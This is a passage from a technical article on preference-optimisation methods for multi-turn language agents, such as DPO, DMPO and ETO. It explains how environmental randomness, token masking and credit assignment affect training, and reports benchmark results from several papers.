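| Success rates of A and B | Correct margin | DPO's margin | Correct ratio of A to B | DPO's ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.1 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 58 |
| 99% and 89% | 0.1 | 2.50 | 2.7 | 75 billion |

Training with a larger β would shrink these ratios, but the first case needs β = 0.41 and the second needs β = 2.50, so no single value works for a model that faces both kinds of decision. Sampling new pairs from the current policy doesn't help either. If the policy chooses A more often, more pairs contain A twice, but the remaining pairs still favour A by three to two.

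Part of the error comes from the labels. In these pairs success always beats failure, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a trajectory with a reward one point higher wins only 73% of the time. If annotators compared all pairs of trajectories with that much noise in their labels, DPO's margin would be 0.092 in both cases, close to the correct 0.1. The margin would be less accurate for larger rewards. With rewards of 0 and 10 and β = 1, the optimal policy is the same, but the margin would be 0.2 instead of 1. Labels from a checker have no such noise, and in a deterministic environment they make the margin grow without limit, though still in the right direction, which isn't guaranteed in a random environment.

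If rewards can take more than two values, luck can even make DPO favour the worse action. Suppose A always scores 0.6, while B scores 1 in 55% of attempts and 0 in the rest. B's average is lower, at 0.55, but B wins 55% of their comparisons. At β = 0.1, DPO would make B 7.4 times as likely as A.

Some derivations obscure the problem by treating the whole trajectory as the model's choice. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses a single normalising constant, summed over all possible trajectories. This gives the right answer in a deterministic environment. In the 60/50 task, the resulting "optimal" distribution succeeds 99.996% of the time, although no policy can do better than 60%, because it treats the environment's replies as something the model can select. Reinforcement learning researchers had already found a similar mistake in the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict which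 actions led to high total rewards. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that this kind of training fails in random environments.

### Which environments are deterministic

Xiong and colleagues use the trajectory loss for mathematics with a Python interpreter, since the code usually determines its output. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same assumption for software engineering. This is a reasonable approximation, though programs can use random numbers or run out of time on a busy machine. But in conversations, a user can answer the same question in many ways, and Xiong and colleagues say that their loss is then biased and can't lead to the optimal policy.

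With probability at least 0.9, the size of the luck term is at most four times the square root of the sum of its variances at each step. If every step has the same variance, this limit is proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so it is ten times as large for a 100-step task as for a one-step task.

Even with a deterministic program, outcomes can depend on luck if the model can't see everything that determines the replies. Suppose an agent can open one of two drawers to find a key. The key is in the left drawer in 60% of rooms and in the right one in 40%, and the prompt doesn't say which. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 makes the left drawer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the right one. If both attempts in a pair come from the same room, the left drawer wins 60% of the comparisons, and DPO again aims for a ratio of 58. A developer therefore has to check that the text in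 the model's context determines the next reply, even when the simulator is deterministic.

### DMPO: penalising unusual visits

To get rid of the normalising constant, Shi and colleagues change the penalty in the objective. Their method, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), no longer compares the probabilities of actions at each state. It compares how often each policy visits a state and takes a given action there, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If $d^\pi(s,a)$ is this share of visits, the new optimum would be

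$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is now the same for all states, but every step of a trajectory still adds a discounted copy of $\beta \log Z$, so the copies don't cancel between trajectories of different lengths. DMPO therefore applies length normalisation, dividing each trajectory's total by the sum of its discounts, $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$. Each trajectory then contains one $\beta \log Z$, and the two terms cancel.

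The share of visits depends on how the environment behaves, which the developer may not know. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, however, so they cancel in the ratio. The result is the trajectory loss with a weight on each action's log-ratio:

$$\phi(t, T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma^T}$$

| Weight in a five-step trajectory | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
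|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Early actions always count for more, even when γ is almost 1. As γ approaches zero, only the first action counts.

The optimum that this derivation assumes is often impossible to reach. If the reward comes only at the end, the formula puts nearly all visits on successful final actions and almost none on the earlier steps an agent must take to reach them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not be able to achieve this optimum, because each state contains the whole history that led to it. They call DMPO a good approximation and state that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn dynamic environments. For deterministic environments, the derivation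 from $Q$ shows that a loss can do so, at least under DPO's usual assumptions. DMPO also doesn't remove the effect of luck. The 60/50 task has only one action, with a weight of 1, so DMPO is identical to DPO there and has the same target ratio of 58.

Shi and colleagues found that DMPO usually improved slightly on DPO in three text-based simulators: a shopping site (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The preferred trajectories always came from experts, and the dispreferred ones came from a model fine-tuned on expert trajectories. In the "noisy" setting, the dispreferred trajectories included attempts with repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives average rewards over three random seeds.

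| Test set | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest difference was a loss of 0.041 on familiar household tasks. When the researchers removed the noisy trajectories, DMPO with Llama-2 scored 0.701 on WebShop and 0.724 and 0.617 on the two ScienceWorld sets. ETO, an earlier method that applies ordinary DPO to trajectories from repeated exploration, scored 0.698, 0.685 and 0.611 on the same three.

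The weights may explain these gains better than the cancelled constant does. DPO's performance fell quickly as the noisy trajectories got longer, while DMPO's barely changed. A small γ, which largely ignores the later steps, worked best with noisy data, and a larger γ worked best with clean data. Both patterns suggest that DMPO helps by giving less weight to long stretches of useless text late in a failed attempt. None of the three environments includes a live website or a human user, so the tests also provide little evidence about the effects of luck.

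### Leaving the environment's text out of the loss

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor, one for the model's actions and one for the environment's replies:

$$P_\pi(\tau \mid s_0) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the environment's reply to action $a_t$. Its probability $P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the same whichever policy is acting, so it cancels when the loss divides one policy's probability of the trajectory by the other's. This holds even if the environment is random.

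Software that treats a trajectory as one long response replaces these probabilities with the language model's own probabilities of writing the environment's replies. The model's probabilities change during training, so they don't cancel, and the model can lower the loss by getting better or worse at predicting text it never has to write. Suppose a failed attempt contains an error message of 500 tokens, and training makes each of those tokens 1% less likely. The dispreferred trajectory's log-ratio falls by 5, which raises the margin by 0.5 at β = 0.1. The pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.50 to 0.38, although the model's actions haven't changed.

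The solution is to mask the environment's tokens, as *CriticSearch* does with search results, so that they stay in the context but are left out of the sums in the loss. *T2SPO* (2026) describes the same rule for GRPO's probability ratios.

Xiong and colleagues tested how much masking matters. Their models solved mathematics problems by reasoning and writing Python code over up to six rounds. In each of three training iterations, a model attempted every problem 30 times, and the researchers paired a randomly chosen correct attempt with a randomly chosen incorrect one. They discarded attempts that reached the right answer by ignoring an error in the code. Their method, M-DPO, is the trajectory loss with masking. The printed formula for the loss swaps the preferred and dispreferred trajectories by mistake. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH, a harder set of problems.

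| Model | Before preference training | Iterative DPO without masking | Iterative M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking added between 1.1 and 2.5 points. It also helped in all eight comparisons with KTO, a related method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad. The individual gains are small and may partly reflect chance, but every comparison favoured masking. Xiong and colleagues note that badly written code can produce long, strange output, and that training a model to predict such output can damage its reasoning.

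They also trained Gemma-1.1 with a third of the attempts taken from the previous iteration's model. It scored 83.9 and 51.2, compared with 83.1 and 49.5 when the current model made all the attempts. The slightly off-policy mixture probably helped because it was more varied. Keeping the reference policy frozen lowered the scores to 79.9 and 48.0. Adding a fine-tuning term on the preferred trajectories, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, reduced the scores to 81.7 and 49.5, but it helped a version of the model that had been fine-tuned only briefly beforehand.

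The gains came mostly from the models producing good solutions more often. With more than 16 attempts at each problem, models with and without preference training solved about the same number of problems. Preference training therefore did little to extend the range of problems the models could solve.

### Taking luck out of the comparison

The simplest way to average out luck is to use the rewards themselves instead of labels. Richemond and colleagues do this for single responses by training a value function $V$ alongside the policy, with a squared error:

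$$\Big( R - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big)^2$$

A squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average of its target. In the 60/50 task, $V$ plus the log-ratio term would therefore settle at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives the correct ratio of 2.7. The method doesn't need pairs, but it requires learning a second function, and it was designed for tasks with one response.

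Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) avoid the second function in *Regressing the Relative Future*. Their method, REFUEL, takes two responses from the same point in a conversation, continues each conversation to the end, and scores both. It then fits the difference between the responses' log-ratios to the difference in final reward, again with a squared error. Randomness in the user's replies adds noise to each difference but doesn't bias the average. In tests with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed the 70-billion-parameter model in long conversations, and REFUEL beat DPO. But REFUEL also trains on fresh conversations from the current policy, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from correctly handling the randomness in the user's replies.

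For preference labels, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck in each trajectory, then correcting the margin for it. They did not build this, and they note that it would blur the distinction between direct preference methods and reinforcement learning. *ShiQ* (2025) instead builds its loss from the equations that link each state's value to the next state's. It was developed for text, where transitions are deterministic, but its results generally hold for random transitions too.

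The trajectory loss would also be correct as it is, even in a random environment, if annotators preferred the trajectory with the better decisions, whatever its outcome. Its margin is the sum of $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ over the actions, which measures the quality of the decisions and excludes luck. In the 60/50 task, these annotators would favour A over B 52.5% of the time, and the margin would be exactly 0.1. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) builds on this idea, arguing that people's preferences fit regret (how far the decisions fall short of the best ones) better than total reward.

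*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested the two kinds of label with simulated preferences in small grid worlds, where some destinations were safe and others risky. Each test used ten worlds and 3,000 pairs per world. Learning from regret-based preferences gave near-optimal behaviour in every world under all four reward settings. Learning from noisy preferences based on total reward failed in all ten worlds under one of the settings. For language agents, regret-based labels would have to come from a person or model that can judge each decision by what the agent knew at the time, because a program that checks only the final result can't provide them.

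## Why comparing whole trajectories says little about single actions

A preference between two long trajectories gives little guidance about any one action, even in a deterministic environment, where the trajectory loss is sound. The label doesn't show which actions caused the outcome. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it gives each trajectory a single score, and both approaches learn little from tasks that the agent almost always fails. Long trajectories also magnify any difference between the policy that collected the data and the current policy. This problem affects every method that trains on a fixed dataset, including supervised fine-tuning.

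### One label for forty actions

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Identifying one decisive step among 20 takes at least five labels, because four labels can distinguish only 16 cases.

Outcome rewards are similarly sparse. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article on low-cost fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that reinforcement learning gets about one bit from each attempt, while supervised learning gets more as the number of tokens grows. In one of its mathematics runs, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, yet the models learned well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats such success as a puzzle, since a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Models can evidently learn from such sparse information, but they need many attempts.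 In DPO, the preference label gives at most one bit for two trajectories, whereas scoring each one as pass or fail can give two. If an expert wrote the preferred trajectory, its text provides information beyond the label.

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug twice, taking 20 steps each time. At step 7 it edits the parser in one attempt and the formatter in the other. The bug is in the parser, so the first attempt succeeds and the second fails. No other step affects the outcome. With $m$ for the margin, the DPO update on this pair follows

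$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{20} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{20} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)\Big)$$

The same factor multiplies all 40 terms. If the first six steps of both attempts match word for word, their 12 terms cancel, leaving 28. Only two of these concern the decisive choice, the edit at step 7. From step 8 the contexts differ, so the terms for identical actions no longer cancel. For example, running the tests is sensible after either edit, but the update makes it more likely after the right edit and less likely after the wrong one.

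Two attempts usually differ from the start, which makes the decisive choice even harder to find. In a simple model of a 20-step task, the agent has two equally likely options at each step, each step has its own parameter, and the outcome depends only on step 7. A successful and a failed attempt always differ at step 7, and they differ at each of the other 19 steps half the time. The update therefore also changes an average of 9.5 irrelevant choices, and the decisive choice accounts for only a tenth of the growth in the margin.

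Over many pairs, the irrelevant changes tend to cancel because each option appears equally often in successes and failures. If the average push on the decisive choice has size 1, the combined push on the other 19 choices has a typical size of $\sqrt{9.5/n}$ after $n$ pairs, which is 3.1 for one pair, about 1 for ten and 0.3 for a hundred.

GRPO works in much the same way. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards and no clipping, its update for one group of attempts is

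$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\times\;\text{average of}\;\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^+) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, and the average is over every pairing of a success $\tau^+$ with a failure $\tau^-$. DPO uses the same differences with different positive weights. The paper concludes that the two methods share an optimisation direction. That is true for a single task at the first DPO update, when every pair has the same weight, but later the weights vary, so the two methods' combined updates can point in different directions.

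One part of the credit problem is specific to DPO. DPO gives a pair less weight as its total margin grows, and many small changes can add up to a large margin. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each of 50 preferred actions by 1.1 and divides that of each of 50 dispreferred actions by 1.1. At β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.95 and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. At β = 0.5, the margin is 4.8 and the weight is 0.008, so the pair has almost no further effect, although the probability of the decisive action may have risen only from 50% to 55%. GRPO's advantages depend on the rewards, so they don't shrink as these small changes add up.

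### How routine steps drown the signal

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, calculate how much noise irrelevant steps add. They call a state routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and critical otherwise. The decision density $\rho$ is the average share of a trajectory's states that are critical, which is 1/20 in the coding example.

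Trajectory-level methods such as GRPO give every action in a trajectory the same advantage, while step-level methods such as PPO give each action its own. At a routine state, where the reward doesn't depend on the action, a perfect value function gives an advantage of zero, so the step drops out of a step-level update. A trajectory-level method still makes the action more or less likely. These changes average to zero, but each one adds variance.

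If the number of critical steps stays fixed while routine steps are added, the variance of the trajectory-level update grows in proportion to the trajectory's length. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{step-level}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{trajectory-level}}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

Under this analysis, length alone does no harm, so a 200-step task in which every step matters would suffer less dilution than a 20-step task with one decision. The formula gives an upper limit on the advantage of a step-level method. The actual advantage would be smaller if the policy nearly always takes the same action in routine states, because those states then add little noise, and it would also shrink because real value functions make errors. Random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ change the right-hand side to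 $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}$. Ignoring constants, a density of 0.02 would give an advantage of 7.1 with a perfect value function and 3.8 with $\sigma^2 = 0.05$. Systematic errors could push the update in the wrong direction.

Pernot and Retault tested the formula in an artificial environment called Diluted Doors. An agent makes four choices, each time trying to pick the correct door out of four. Up to 50 routine steps follow each choice, and each step offers four paths that don't affect the reward. The final reward is the share of the four choices the agent got right. The policy was a small transformer with about 30,000 parameters.

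| | Every step critical | One step in 51 critical |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a trajectory | 4 | 204 |
| Signal-to-noise advantage of the step-level method | 2.3 | 17.4 |
| Updates to reach an average reward of 0.9, step-level | 76 to 78 | 102 |
| Updates to reach an average reward of 0.9, trajectory-level | 76 to 78 | 225 |

The signal-to-noise advantage followed the formula closely, with a fitted exponent of −0.508 instead of −0.5. This advantage grew more than sevenfold, but the trajectory-level method came to need only about twice as many training updates. The step-level method also ran eight extra attempts from each visited state to estimate its value, which the update counts leave out.

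There were no tests on language model agents, and nobody has measured $\rho$ for them. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) improved a web research agent by training on comparisons at only about 16% of the steps, which fits a low decision density. But they chose steps where the agent had gone wrong and a stronger model's action led to success, so the figure leaves out critical steps that the agent got right. Finer comparisons also don't always help much. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an average of 63.5 for a method that compares whole trajectories and 63.8 for one that compares what follows from individual steps.

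The analysis assumes that the current policy generates the trajectories, and it covers GRPO rather than DPO. In the 20-step model, the pushes from routine steps also cancel on average under DPO, because the same policy wrote the successes and the failures. With off-policy pairs, they may not cancel. Suppose an expert wrote every preferred trajectory and chooses one of the two equivalent options 80% of the time at each routine step, while the agent chooses each half the time. Each routine step then pushes the agent towards the expert's habit by 0.3 on average, compared with 1 for the decisive step. Over 19 steps the combined push has size 1.3, and adding more pairs doesn't reduce it. With off-policy data, routine steps can therefore teach the agent irrelevant habits as well as add noise.

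### How small differences multiply

If the data-collecting policy takes an action 55% of the time and the current policy takes it 50% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.1. These ratios multiply over a trajectory.

| Actions, each with a ratio of 1.1 | Ratio for the whole trajectory |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 117 |
| 200 | 190 million |

Differences in opposite directions partly cancel. If each of 50 ratios were 1.1 or 1/1.1 at random, the overall ratio would typically be within a factor of about two of 1. The larger figures apply when a trajectory consistently reflects habits that the current policy lacks, as an expert's trajectory may. DPO does not correct for this mismatch. In principle, one could do so by multiplying each pair's loss by the overall ratios of its trajectories, but a few trajectories would then dominate training. WPO's per-token average avoids this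 problem but no longer corrects the mismatch exactly.

Errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, finishes $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$. At 98% per step, it gets through 50 steps 36% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps $H$ at which the chance of an error-free run falls to one half:

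$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so that one-point gain roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage.

Assuming that steps are independent can overestimate the chance of success. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, they edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this also happened with larger models. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because it assumes that any error makes the task fail, whereas a coding agent can see a failed test and fix its mistake.

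Recovery of that kind depends on what the agent does after an error, and expert trajectories contain few examples of this. In a 50-step task, an agent that is 98% accurate at each step takes an average of about 18 steps with at least one error already behind it. If the expert never makes a mistake, its data includes none of the states that follow one. As Shi and colleagues explain, a model trained only to imitate an expert has no guidance outside the states the expert visited, so one error can lead to more.

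Pairs that match an expert's success with the agent's own failure include some of the states that the agent's errors lead to, but only on the dispreferred side. DPO makes the agent's actions in those states less likely, including sensible attempts to recover, but doesn't teach it what it should have done instead. As training changes the policy, the agent also starts to make errors that aren't in the dataset. Online DPO, PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the current policy, so they reach the states its latest errors lead to. They teach the agent how to recover only if some of its sampled attempts succeed.

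### When almost every attempt fails

If an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the chance that two attempts include one success and one failure is $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98$, or about 4%. Even a good agent can have a success rate this low on a long task, since one that gets 92.5% of steps right completes 50 steps without an error only 2% of the time.

More attempts per task make it likelier that at least one succeeds and one fails.

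| Success rate | Two attempts | Eight attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 72.6% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 72.6% |

GRPO, like DPO, needs both successes and failures on the same task, so at a 2% success rate about 85% of groups of eight are unusable under either method. Larger groups make more tasks usable but don't reduce the number of attempts needed. With two attempts per task, a developer needs about 51 attempts for each usable pair, and with eight, about 54 for each usable task. If every attempt takes 50 steps, one comparison requires more than 2,500 calls to the environment.

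These figures apply when every task has the same success rate. If the agent always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is still 2%, but repeated attempts at a task will never produce a group with both successes and failures. The developer then needs easier tasks, partial credit or a successful trajectory from another source.

### ETO: pairing failures with expert successes

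Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) takes its successes from experts. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced it and tested it on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, the same three simulators as in the DMPO experiments. The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on expert trajectories, with the environment's text masked. The experts were people, GPT-4 or a search program, depending on the task, and each action came with a written reason.
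2. Let this agent attempt every training task once.
3. Compare the final reward of each attempt with that of the expert's trajectory for the same task. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the preferred one. If both earn the same reward, discard the pair.
4. Train on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, using the agent from the start of the round as the reference policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved agent.

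Every task on which the agent does worse than the expert now yields a pair, even if the agent never succeeds. If the agent succeeds 2% of the time and the expert always succeeds, one agent attempt per task yields a usable pair 98% of the time, compared with 4% for two random agent attempts. The drawback is that the preferred trajectories are off-policy, although the initial fine-tuning brings the agent closer to them.

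The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. ETO ran for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one round on ALFWorld. Rejection sampling fine-tuning adds the agent's own successful trajectories to the expert data.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
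| Best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO did best on every test set, and its largest gain was 12 points, on new science tasks. It also improved Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B by 3 to 11 points on WebShop and ScienceWorld. These results show that an agent can learn something useful from comparisons of whole trajectories despite the weak credit assignment. However, the tasks were fairly short, with expert trajectories averaging 5 to 14 turns.

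On WebShop and ScienceWorld, rounds after the second brought no lasting gain, and on ALFWorld the second and third rounds left the agent worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained their web research agent with ETO, but attribute it to the loss, which penalises every step of a failed attempt, including the good ones. Neither group tested its explanation separately, and both causes could contribute.

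The ETO paper acknowledges that its method treats a failed attempt as wrong from the first action, when the agent may have gone wrong only at a later step. The paper also tests a version that compares individual actions. The agent followed the expert up to some step, then chose its own action and finished the task, and the final reward decided whether that action was better or worse than the expert's. With ETO's usual settings, this version cut the WebShop score to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β raised it to 62.8, slightly below supervised fine-tuning, and a mixture of whole-trajectory and single-action pairs reached 64.3. A single continuation is a poor test of an action, because the agent can choose a good action and still fail through a later mistake.

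A further experiment used no expert data. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 17.9 on WebShop without further training, and DPO on pairs of its own attempts lowered the score to 12.5. Fine-tuning on its best attempts instead raised the score to 48.4, and adding ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2. Because WebShop gives partial credit, pairs were available from the start, but many probably compared two poor attempts. This fits the earlier finding that weak models benefit more from outside responses than from their own.

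### What an ordering leaves out

WebShop scores a purchase between 0 and 1 according to how well it matches the request. In one of ETO's examples, a customer wants a hair growth treatment in the "3pc" option. The fine-tuned agent finds a suitable product but buys it without selecting the option, and scores 0.5. If this attempt is paired with an expert's perfect purchase, it gets the same "rejected" label as an attempt that scored 0.

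If the labels had Bradley-Terry noise, win rates would show the size of the reward gap, since a trajectory with reward 1 would beat one with reward 0.5 in 62% of comparisons and one with reward 0 in 73%. ETO's labels have no such noise because the trajectory with the higher reward always wins, so the win rate is the same whatever the size of the gap.

Suppose three attempts at a task score 0, 0.9 and 1, and a developer trains on all three possible pairs. The middle attempt wins one comparison and loses one, so at the first DPO update the two pushes on it cancel. GRPO gives the three attempts advantages of −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82, which makes the middle attempt more likely. DPO loses the spacing between the scores because it uses pairwise labels, not because it learns from outcomes. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale, so scores of 0, 0.09 and 0.1 would produce the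 same advantages. REFUEL fits the difference in reward directly and keeps both the spacing and the scale.

Equal outcomes cause a different problem. If the expert finishes a household task in 10 steps and the agent finishes it in 30, both get the full reward and ETO discards the pair. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* scores trajectories by cost as well as success:

$$S = R - 0.05\,\frac{U}{U_{\max}} - 0.05\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

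$R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $U$ is the number of tool calls and $T$ the number of steps. The maxima are over all attempts at the same question. The highest- and lowest-scoring of these attempts form the pair. The penalties add up to at most 0.1, so a correct attempt always scores higher than an incorrect one.

Once the scores become a ranking, though, saving one tool call can produce the same label as succeeding instead of failing. The rule also produces a preference pair when every attempt fails. Suppose the agent gives up on one attempt after two steps and one tool call, but on another takes ten steps and eight tool calls and nearly finds the answer. The first attempt scores −0.016 and the second −0.1, so DPO would train the agent to give up early. A developer can prevent this by using the penalties for steps and tool calls only to rank successful attempts.

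Unequal lengths affect the update even when the label ignores costs. If a success takes 10 steps and a failure runs to a limit of 40, DPO pushes the probabilities of 10 actions up and 40 down. If the actions' gradients were equal in size and unrelated in direction, 80% of the margin's initial growth would come from making the actions in the failure less likely. DMPO reduces this imbalance through normalisation and lower weights on late steps. But its weights depend only on an action's position, so a decisive action near the end of a trajectory also counts for less.

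## Comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories

A more direct repair builds each pair from two actions in the same state. In the coding example, both responses would come after the same first six steps, with one editing the parser and the other editing the formatter. The update then has two terms instead of 40, and both concern the decision that mattered. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian et al., 2024) uses such pairs for mathematical reasoning, where each response is one step of a solution.

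Labels are harder to get for single actions than for whole trajectories. A program can check whether an attempt succeeded, but it cannot tell which of two actions halfway through was better. Developers have taken the label from an expert's choice, from a judge, or from the results of further attempts that start after each action.

### Why both actions need the same state

For the optimal policy, the log-ratio of an action times β equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If both actions come from state $s$, the value $V(s)$ cancels:

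$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid s)} = Q(s,a^+) - Q(s,a^-)$$

The left side is the ordinary DPO margin, with the state as the prompt and the action as the response. The formula holds even when the environment's replies vary by chance, because $Q$ averages over them. According to a theorem in *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), DPO on single actions therefore reaches the optimal policy if preferences between actions follow the Bradley-Terry model with $Q$ as the reward. This $Q$ assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards, but real labels rarely reflect that assumption.

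Two attempts seldom reach exactly the same state, so developers have to find matching states or create them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) groups a web agent's steps by goal, web address and page content, then pairs an action that passed an automatic check with one that failed, such as setting a priority to "High" or to "Low" on the same page. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) creates a match by making the agent continue from the same history twice, once using a stored skill and once skipping it. The method ranks the two continuations by outcome and efficiency. The loss covers only the first few turns of each continuation, so the preference label doesn't apply to later actions.

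*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* compares actions from states that match only roughly. It aligns the steps of a good and a bad attempt with a similarity score, which adds one point if the actions are the same, one if the tools are the same, and up to one for overlap in the agent's memory. The score therefore favours steps where both attempts did the same thing, which offer the least to compare. The preference label also still comes from the whole attempt.

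### Prior authorisation: splitting the loss into steps

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) uses an even looser match, by step number alone. Prior authorisation is an insurer's advance approval of a medical procedure. The agent retrieves sections of the coverage rules one at a time and chooses when to stop. Each retrieval reduces the reward by 0.1, and the final decision adds 1 if it is right or subtracts 1 if it is wrong. The policy is a small network, not a language model, and it learns from 2,000 recorded episodes.

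Trajectory-level DPO could not generalise to episodes longer than the 3 to 8 steps seen in training, although the tests allowed up to 20. The researchers therefore paired single actions, matching the action at each step of a high-return episode with the action at the same step of a low-return one.

| Method | Correct decisions | Average steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on single steps | 92.0% | 10.6 | −0.12 |
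| Imitation | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 62.5% | 3.4 | 0.01 |

Imitation also ran to 20 steps, so an agent doesn't need preference pairs to go beyond the training lengths. DPO did better by learning to stop earlier without losing accuracy. Sharifullin and colleagues call it the strongest policy overall, though implicit Q-learning, another offline method, earned a higher return. They give no accuracy for trajectory-level DPO, so the size of the improvement over it is unknown. The two actions in a pair also usually come from different states, and their label comes from the whole episode. The study therefore supports splitting the loss into steps, but it doesn't test pairs that isolate one decision.

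### Agentic-DPO: the expert's action against the model's likeliest mistake

Expert trajectories provide a state and a good action at every step. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, get the other half of the pair from the model in training:

1. Fine-tune the model on the expert trajectories, and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. At each of a sample of expert steps, let the current model propose four actions, without carrying any of them out.
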